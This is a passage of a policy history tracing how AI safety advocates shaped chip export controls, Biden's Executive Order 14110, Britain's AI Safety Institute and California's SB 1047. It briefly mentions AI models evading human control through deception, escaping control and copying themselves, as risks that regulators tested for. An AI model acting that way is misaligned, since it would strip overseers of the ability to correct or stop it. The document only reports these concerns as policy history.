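Alan Estevez, a Pentagon veteran, took charge of export controls at Commerce in spring 2022. According to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, he soon began hearing from White House officials, including Matheny and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff, who met him over breakfast to discuss AI and chips. Several former officials credited Chhabra's determination with getting the strategy adopted. Chhabra and Saif Khan had both been fellows at CSET. Khan had written some of its work on chip supply chains and joined the council's staff in 2021. Semafor, a news site, later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the controls.

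Estevez's account is useful because he did not come from this network. He recalled that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", but not about the direction of the policy, so the former CSET staff did not have to persuade a hostile department to adopt it. Matheny left in June, before the rule appeared.

The technical details of the 2022 rule also suggest that the people who shaped it understood how companies build large AI models. A chip needed a licence if it both calculated above a set speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip. A missile doesn't need thousands of linked chips, although a supercomputer that simulates nuclear explosions might. In a 2020 paper for CSET, Buchanan had described computing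 power as one of the three ingredients of modern AI, with data and algorithms. Nvidia then sold China a version with slower links, and in October 2023 Commerce rewrote the test to cover it. That month Matheny told RAND's staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", the *Examiner* reports.

### China, or AI risk?

In public, officials justified the controls entirely by competition with China. The department said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit run by a think tank that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was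 no longer enough. The United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. The administration's goal went beyond that of Schmidt's commission, which had asked for a two-generation lead the year before. The American Institute of Physics reported that the administration also acted without public commitments from allies, although the commission had wanted coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment.

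None of these official reasons concerns AI systems escaping human control. The case that AI risk was also a motive rests on who the designers were and what they did later. In December 2024, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked Buchanan whether the administration's AI policies were consistent, and Buchanan replied that they were "written by the same people", according to a transcript on The Cipher Brief (2024). He was defending a record that by then included safety measures as well as the chip controls. But people can have two aims, so shared authorship doesn't show that one policy was a disguise for the other.

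Other evidence fits a sincere concern about China. The Trump administration had already cut off chips to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop its leading equipment maker from selling its most advanced machines to China. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added urgency to steps that were "well under way", according to an official quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Some tightening would probably have come without CSET. Its alumni more likely affected the choice of AI chips as the target, the technical test, and how quickly a small department could write it.

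People worried about AI risk had a real argument for the controls. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can count and restrict them far more easily than software. If Chinese developers fell behind, American ones might feel less pressure to hurry and have time to test their systems. Open Philanthropy had made the opposite argument when it founded the center. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead could intensify the race, give China a strong reason to build its own chips, and make it less willing to discuss accidents. The rule also did not require American developers to use any of their lead to improve safety.

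Framing AI as a competition with China brought support that AI risk could not have attracted in 2022. Officials who had never heard of superintelligence could agree with people who feared it that China should not have advanced AI chips, but they agreed only on that. By the end of 2022 the government had restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China, but it had not required any American company to test an AI model before releasing it. A company that opposed such a requirement could now use the administration's own words to argue that it would shrink the American lead over China.

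## AI risk becomes executive policy in London and Washington, 2023

### ChatGPT and the proposals already written

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free program that answered questions and wrote essays in fluent English. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, used a laptop in the Oval Office to show President Biden what such systems could do. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) traces the executive order that Biden signed later that year to the shock of ChatGPT. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) dates the demonstration to April and adds that Biden saw fake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog.

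ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event. Birkland's definition requires actual or possible harm to a particular place or group, and the release hurt nobody in particular. But it let ministers and senators see for themselves how fast the technology was moving, which no conference or report had done. People could still draw different conclusions from it. Biden's staff talked most about faked voices and images, for which the obvious remedies are labels and fraud laws. People who had read Bostrom worried about the next few generations of AI and wanted governments to test models before release.

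Proposals for testing and tracking advanced AI existed before 2023. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a British researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. That year the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a small London think tank with donors from the effective altruism movement, published *Future Proof*, which urged the British government to prepare for extreme risks and bring in technical AI experts. Whittlestone later became the think tank's head of AI policy.

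In Washington, Ben Buchanan and a few colleagues on the White House staff had believed since 2021 that computing power was the key to AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he credits this belief to a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", by Dario Amodei and others, which showed that models improved predictably as developers trained them with more computation. Other officials had worked on discrimination and privacy, and in October 2022 they published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

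On 8 March 2023 Jason Matheny, by then the head of RAND, gave a Senate committee eight proposals. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested treating AI hardware as critical infrastructure and considering rules to track its location and use. He also wanted officials to consider a regulatory framework for AI, and to spend more on biodefense because AI might help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. His proposals drew on the language of the earlier cybersecurity and biosecurity campaigns.

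### Two open letters

Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content and public money for safety research. According to *FLI open letter*, a forum post, the signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

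No company paused, and no government forced one to. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. People in the White House briefing room laughed on 30 March when a reporter asked the press secretary about an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped indefinitely.

The letter's lesser requests were more successful. Seven months later, Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters and told officials to develop guidance on watermarking. But Matheny had suggested tracking AI hardware and requiring watermarks two weeks before the letter appeared, so the letter was at most one source of these ideas.

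On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit whose main donor was Open Philanthropy, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no particular policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. The signers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

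The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of views people can express without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. Like the advocates of biodefense, he wanted them in place before a disaster.

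The 2015 letter from Puerto Rico had attracted signatures by leaving out extinction. The 2023 statement named it, so its signatures are much better evidence that leading researchers took the danger seriously, though they don't show how likely the researchers thought it was. Signing required nothing further of company heads, and critics suspected they liked the statement because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from harms that were already happening.

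The same day, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking "very carefully" at the statement, though he had already begun to act.

### London, March to November

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI regulation that proposed no new law or regulator and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, based on the group that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Safety was only part of the taskforce's brief, which also included helping Britain build and adopt foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models such as the one behind ChatGPT).

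Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street on 24 May. The official account listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". On 7 June, as Sunak travelled to Washington, the government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Five days later he told a London technology conference that the three companies had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce.

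Hogarth was a technology investor with stakes in more than 50 AI companies. In April he had written an essay for the *Financial Times* arguing that companies must slow down the race to "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. Under his leadership the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. The advocates did not create the taskforce or its budget, which predated both the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement, but they had more influence on how it spent the money.

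Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who chaired the government's new research funding agency, prepared the summit for Sunak with Jonathan Black, a diplomat. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and former political aide, advised Sunak on AI. The taskforce's advisory board included Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Center for AI Safety was one of the taskforce's first partners.

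The word "frontier" came from specialists too. In July, researchers led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford research group, published a paper on regulating "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Whittlestone and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were co-authors. The government then used the word in the taskforce's name and the summit's agenda.

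On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. In the same speech he read out in full the extinction statement, the advocates' central claim. He then said that people should not lose sleep over this risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Seven months earlier, the government had mentioned the risk only in passing.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration stating that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies made a non-binding agreement that governments should help test models before and after release. Bengio was to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

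The guest list included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, RAND and Open Philanthropy. It also included critics of the focus on extreme risks, such as the AI Now Institute. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

Sunak also had his own reasons to act. Britain had left the European Union and wanted a role in technology policy, Google DeepMind was based in London, and a testing institute was far cheaper than competing with American companies to build models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had recommended for two years that the government hire technical experts, and it did. Hogarth, GovAI and the companies made the same recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much the centre contributed.

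### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his order on 30 October, two days before the summit. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he told his staff "we can't move at a normal government pace" because he thought the government had been too slow to deal with social media, and that the last review meeting ran for 70 minutes instead of 30. It also reports that he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, joked that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards.

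This is the third story about a president and a work of fiction, after *WarGames* and *The Cobra Event*. It explains even less of the policy than the other two, because the film came out in July and senior officials had been meeting the heads of the AI companies since May. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop watermarks. Boak and O'Brien report that the order built on these commitments. Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to deal with AI's existing harms.

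The resulting order was very long, with eight guiding principles covering workers, consumers, civil rights, privacy and competition as well as safety. Buchanan said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the order made the vision in the AI Bill of Rights more concrete. The advocates of preparing for extreme risks got most of what they wanted in section 4.

That section applied to "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as general models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples include making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, powerful automated hacking, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.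 In 2016 officials had concluded that worries about the last of these should have little effect on policy. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies that were developing such models, or showed an intention to, to report:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack
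- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how they protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events or a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

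Companies had to inform the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model, and officials gained no power to stop them. Lawyers still disputed the legal authority for this requirement. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argued that the act is about producing and stockpiling physical goods and that compulsory disclosure stretched it beyond its purpose. Officials could answer that the act also lets the government collect information from industry, and that the Commerce Department had long used it for compulsory surveys of defence suppliers. But those surveys were usually meant to find weak points in supply, while the new reports were mainly about whether products were dangerous.

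### Why 10²⁶, and why less for biology

Before a model is trained, officials can't tell what it will be able to do, but the company knows roughly how much computation the training will use. The order therefore used computation as a stand-in for danger until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. Companies had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins.

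The larger figure is the total for the whole training run, although KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* gives it as a number of calculations per second. The order's separate threshold for computing clusters is a speed, 10²⁰ operations per second. At full efficiency, a cluster that fast would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

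*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes thresholds as a way to catch future models. The general threshold in Biden's executive order was several times higher than any system of 2023 had needed, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The rule therefore caused the companies little trouble at first. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took a model above the threshold. Under the order, a developer could have built such a model but would have had to report it.

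The order gives no reason for the lower biological threshold, but the reason may be that biological models were trained with far less computation. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred models trained on biological data. Leading ones took 10²² operations or somewhat more to train. The largest, a protein model from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, took about 6 × 10²³. Reaching the general threshold would have taken more than 160 times as many operations, so that threshold alone would have covered none of these models.

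Smaller models can still be dangerous if they are specialised. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, design tools trained on biological data can help create novel biological agents, including viruses. The US executive order's drafters presumably wanted early notice of these tools even though they used little computation.

The lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences, which left an obvious gap. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations could take in all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in the main public databases, yet fall below the higher threshold and be exempt from the lower one because most of its data would be ordinary text. Such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller models that the rule covered. The rule was also about to affect many more developers, because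 more than a dozen biological models were within a factor of ten of the lower threshold and the computation used to train such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year.

Section 4 also required the White House science office to create a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which led to the purchasing rules of April 2024. CSET explained that the rules would cover most biological research through federal grants but would not cover a lone attacker without a grant.

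### What RAND contributed

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order. His letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) relies heavily on Politico's December 2023 reporting. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order, and Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4. RAND told Politico that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role", but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise when officials asked.

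These accounts are compatible, because RAND's researchers could have drafted text at the White House's request without Matheny taking part. Cruz opposed the order, calling it a plan to control speech, and he wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND did not deny that it had helped.

Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott ran RAND's centre for technology and security policy and had worked on technology at the White House. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) matches section 4 of the order only in part.

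| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large AI clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report them; cloud companies must report large training runs by foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Same figure, but developers only report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | No independent review and no power to hold a model back |
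| Companies and government can share safety problems in a legal "safe harbor" | Absent |
| Gene synthesis suppliers check their customers | Part of the screening framework |
| Suppliers screen DNA orders above about 50 base pairs | Screening framework, with no length set |

The order omits two of the six recommendations, including the strongest, which would have given the government power similar to what it has over rocket launches. It also weakens the second recommendation from a duty to protect models to a duty to describe how they are protected. Still, the two documents overlap closely on clusters, the computing threshold and DNA, given that they were published six weeks apart.

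The dates do not show who influenced whom. If RAND's staff were already helping with the draft in September, Alstott may have been recommending what he knew was coming. The ideas were also common among specialists. In July, Anderljung's paper on frontier AI had used 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold. That month the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, recommended borrowing practices from computer security, including incident response plans and safeguards designed in from the start (CNAS (2023)). Alstott testified alongside witnesses from CSIS and CSET (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023)). On DNA, CSET notes that experts had recommended screening for nearly two decades.

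People at RAND and the White House had worked together and already agreed, so the two were not really separate influences. White House staff such as Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired, did not need RAND to persuade them. Landers and Barr report that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead on the national security recommendations, and that former president Barack Obama pressed company heads and advised Biden throughout.

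The grants came from the same circle. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October, the month of the order. Matheny used the gifts for a training programme in technology policy, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Three later gifts brought the total to $27 million, including $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. These sums were small for RAND, which gets most of its income from the federal government, but large for the handful of people there who worked on AI.

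Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the grants do not mention the order. Matheny's tie to Anthropic raised a sharper question about conflicts of interest. In 2023 he was one of five trustees of a body that would choose some of the company's directors, while RAND was advising on rules that would apply to the company. Cruz's letter describes him as still a trustee in September 2024, but Anthropic has said he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts.

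RAND's staff probably wrote or improved parts of section 4, and may be why its thresholds and reporting duties were so precise. Biden would very likely have issued an order on AI without them, because ChatGPT, the companies' commitments and pressure from his own party all made one likely. But he might well have left out the computing threshold if nobody in or near the White House had known how to write one.

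### Two governments, four signs

| Sign of priority | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Sunak's announcements and personal sponsorship | Executive Order 14110 |
| Office with staff | Taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute within NIST |
| New money | £100 million | Very little |
| Duties that bind others | None | Reports from developers and cluster owners; DNA screening for grant holders |

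Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit. In March 2024 Congress allowed the institute to spend up to $10 million that year, less than a tenth of Britain's initial funding. The administration probably hired more than 1,000 people for AI work across the government in 2023 and 2024, Buchanan told ChinaTalk, but most agencies had to find the money in their existing budgets.

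Neither institute could force a company to submit a model for testing. Buchanan described the American one as "totally non-regulatory", and OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with it in August 2024. Anthropic had already let the British institute test a model before releasing it that June. Buchanan said the companies lacked the government's knowledge of biological weapons, which gave them a reason to cooperate, but they could also stop. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) still judged that the American government was "playing catch-up" and that technical expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies.

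Biden's reporting duty was the first binding federal requirement on AI developers motivated by worries about extreme risk. It depended on an executive order and a disputed reading of an old statute, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Sunak had imposed no duties on developers, so he did not face this problem.

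## The reaction against AI safety advocates, 2023–2025

### Who paid the fellows?

On 13 October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader prepare AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

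Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because the fellows worked on subjects in which their funder had policy goals. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a separate foundation.

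Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing them. But in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

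Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so they were not "hidden". Politico's better evidence of quiet influence was an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott of RAND sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the proposal was unfinished. The proposal had little visible effect, since Congress passed no licensing law and Biden's executive order required no licences.

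The fellows worked on issues their funders cared about. The Washington Examiner later found that Horizon had published profiles of two fellows who worked on export controls, one of whom had supported the controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

The story also grew as people repeated it. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) presented the fellowships as "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials from inside. It also reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Moskovitz's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The critics could fairly answer that lobbyists must register and, unlike the fellows, don't work on a senator's staff.

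### Letters from Congress

In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, which was setting up the American AI Safety Institute and planning a research partnership with RAND. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST officials had told committee staff on 2 November that they meant to fund two outside groups, without apparent competition, but later left this out of a public meeting and a briefing for congressional staff. The lawmakers also cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as research that had not gone through academic peer review.

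This complaint was about procedure, and some of the people who made it wanted the institute to succeed. In February 2024 two signers of the letter, Democrat Haley Stevens and Republican Jay Obernolte, asked for another $10 million for the institute (Rep. Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked four agencies which of their AI staff were paid by outside organisations. His letter to the commerce secretary noted that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days of Biden's executive order on AI while hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and asked who had done the work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Nobody had a full answer, and government auditors had found in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies borrowed outside staff (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024).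 Cruz had a good case for better records, but much less support for his claim that large AI companies were using loaned staff to write rules against their competitors.

That November he asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have registered as a foreign agent. GovAI, based in Britain, had given evidence to the Senate, met policymakers in Washington and co-hosted a conference with the British AI Safety Institute in San Francisco. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites research collaboration with the British institute but no instruction or payment from the British government. The law can also cover people who lobby for a private foreign organisation, so the question was not frivolous. GovAI told Reuters that it knew of the request. Others have continued such attacks. In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden asked the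 Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy, including through "foreign-linked nonprofits", according to his office.

Cruz's letters probably did more to change what "AI safety" meant to Republicans than to expose anyone. He told RAND that Biden's order on AI was a way to control speech, and pointed to RAND's government contracts for research on misinformation. He could link AI safety to speech control because Vice President Harris had spoken of disinformation and extreme risks together at the time of the Bletchley summit, and because the order covered discrimination as well as biological weapons.

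### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers who studied discrimination and privacy had a different complaint. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that warnings about existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress gives technology so little time that it may pass only one law, "and if you only have one shot, what do you do?" A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

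Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk draws public concern away from the harms AI is already causing. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

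The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise could be chance after correction for the number of tests. One result fit the critics' theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction, and the larger third experiment found no drop. Across the experiments, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

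Raji and Venkatasubramanian were talking about Congress, though, while Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public who had read a few headlines once. People can worry about two things at the same time, but a committee has limited hearings and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how institutions' agendas, funding and expertise are affected.

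California offers more direct evidence on whether warnings about extinction distract from current harms. In 2024 a state bill against discrimination by automated systems failed. KQED reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, along with nearly 100 companies, including a health insurer and a dating app. People worried about extinction did not stop this bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known harms in the 30 days before he vetoed the state's main bill on extreme risks. One state's record cannot settle the question, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that warnings could distract if they were abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. The Bletchley summit came closer to that description than Biden's order did.

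### Does fear help the biggest companies?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into passing rules that it could afford and smaller rivals could not. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted Sacks's attack, called it "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In the same week OpenAI's chief strategy officer also questioned the motives of safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups saw the comments as an attempt to intimidate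 critics.

Raji had made a similar argument from the left two years earlier, telling Politico that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for such a system, while Clark had opposed one because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden only companies that already had vast resources.

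Both arguments can be right, because they concern different rules. A licence costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so requiring every company to have one favours the large one. A rule that applies only above a very high level of computing power or revenue favours small companies, because it exempts them.

The companies' behaviour is also evidence. If they had expected to profit from safety rules, they should have lobbied for them, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic gave it qualified approval. Anthropic might still gain from rules that made its rivals do tests it already did, and a company can believe in a danger and profit from saying so. But Sacks's charge that Anthropic was damaging start-ups does not fit well with the law he was complaining about. Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's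 commitment to American AI leadership* that the 2025 California law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. The version that legislators passed that August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order.

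Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 an independent auditor would check each developer every year, and the state's attorney general could sue. Independent checks and a bar on releasing dangerous models were the two strongest measures that Alstott had proposed to the Senate in 2023 and that Biden's order had left out.

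The bill divided the industry. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) lists Meta, OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway among its opponents, and reports that they hired lobbying firms whose principals included people with ties to Newsom. Elon Musk supported the bill. So did more than a hundred Hollywood figures, according to Fortune (2024), which also reports that Nancy Pelosi urged a veto. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported.

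Some opponents had little to gain financially. In Roll Call (2024), Mark Surman of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued that developers who publish their models for anyone to adapt could do all the required tests and still be liable for what somebody else did with a modified copy.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it regulated models by their size and ignored whether they were used in dangerous settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

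The point about small models was sound, and Biden's order had addressed it by setting a lower threshold for biological models. But it was an argument for covering more companies, which the bill's opponents would have hated. It seems even less likely to have been the deciding reason for the veto because Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold a year later.

### The order, the summit and the new names

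Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Republican Party had promised this in its July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Developers no longer had to report their tests, and the Commerce Department dropped an unfinished rule that would have required regular reports. The repeal also ended protections unrelated to extreme risk, including some against discrimination. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office while it prepared the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, condemned the repeal in a statement published by the Center for American Progress.

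Trump would probably have repealed Biden's AI order whatever methods the advocates had used. On the day he repealed it, he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of which had no connection to AI or to Open Philanthropy. The campaign by Cruz and others may have ensured that the AI order was on the list, but being a Biden order with a section on civil rights would probably have been enough. The advocates' more avoidable mistake, if they had any choice, was to rely on an order that any later president could cancel.

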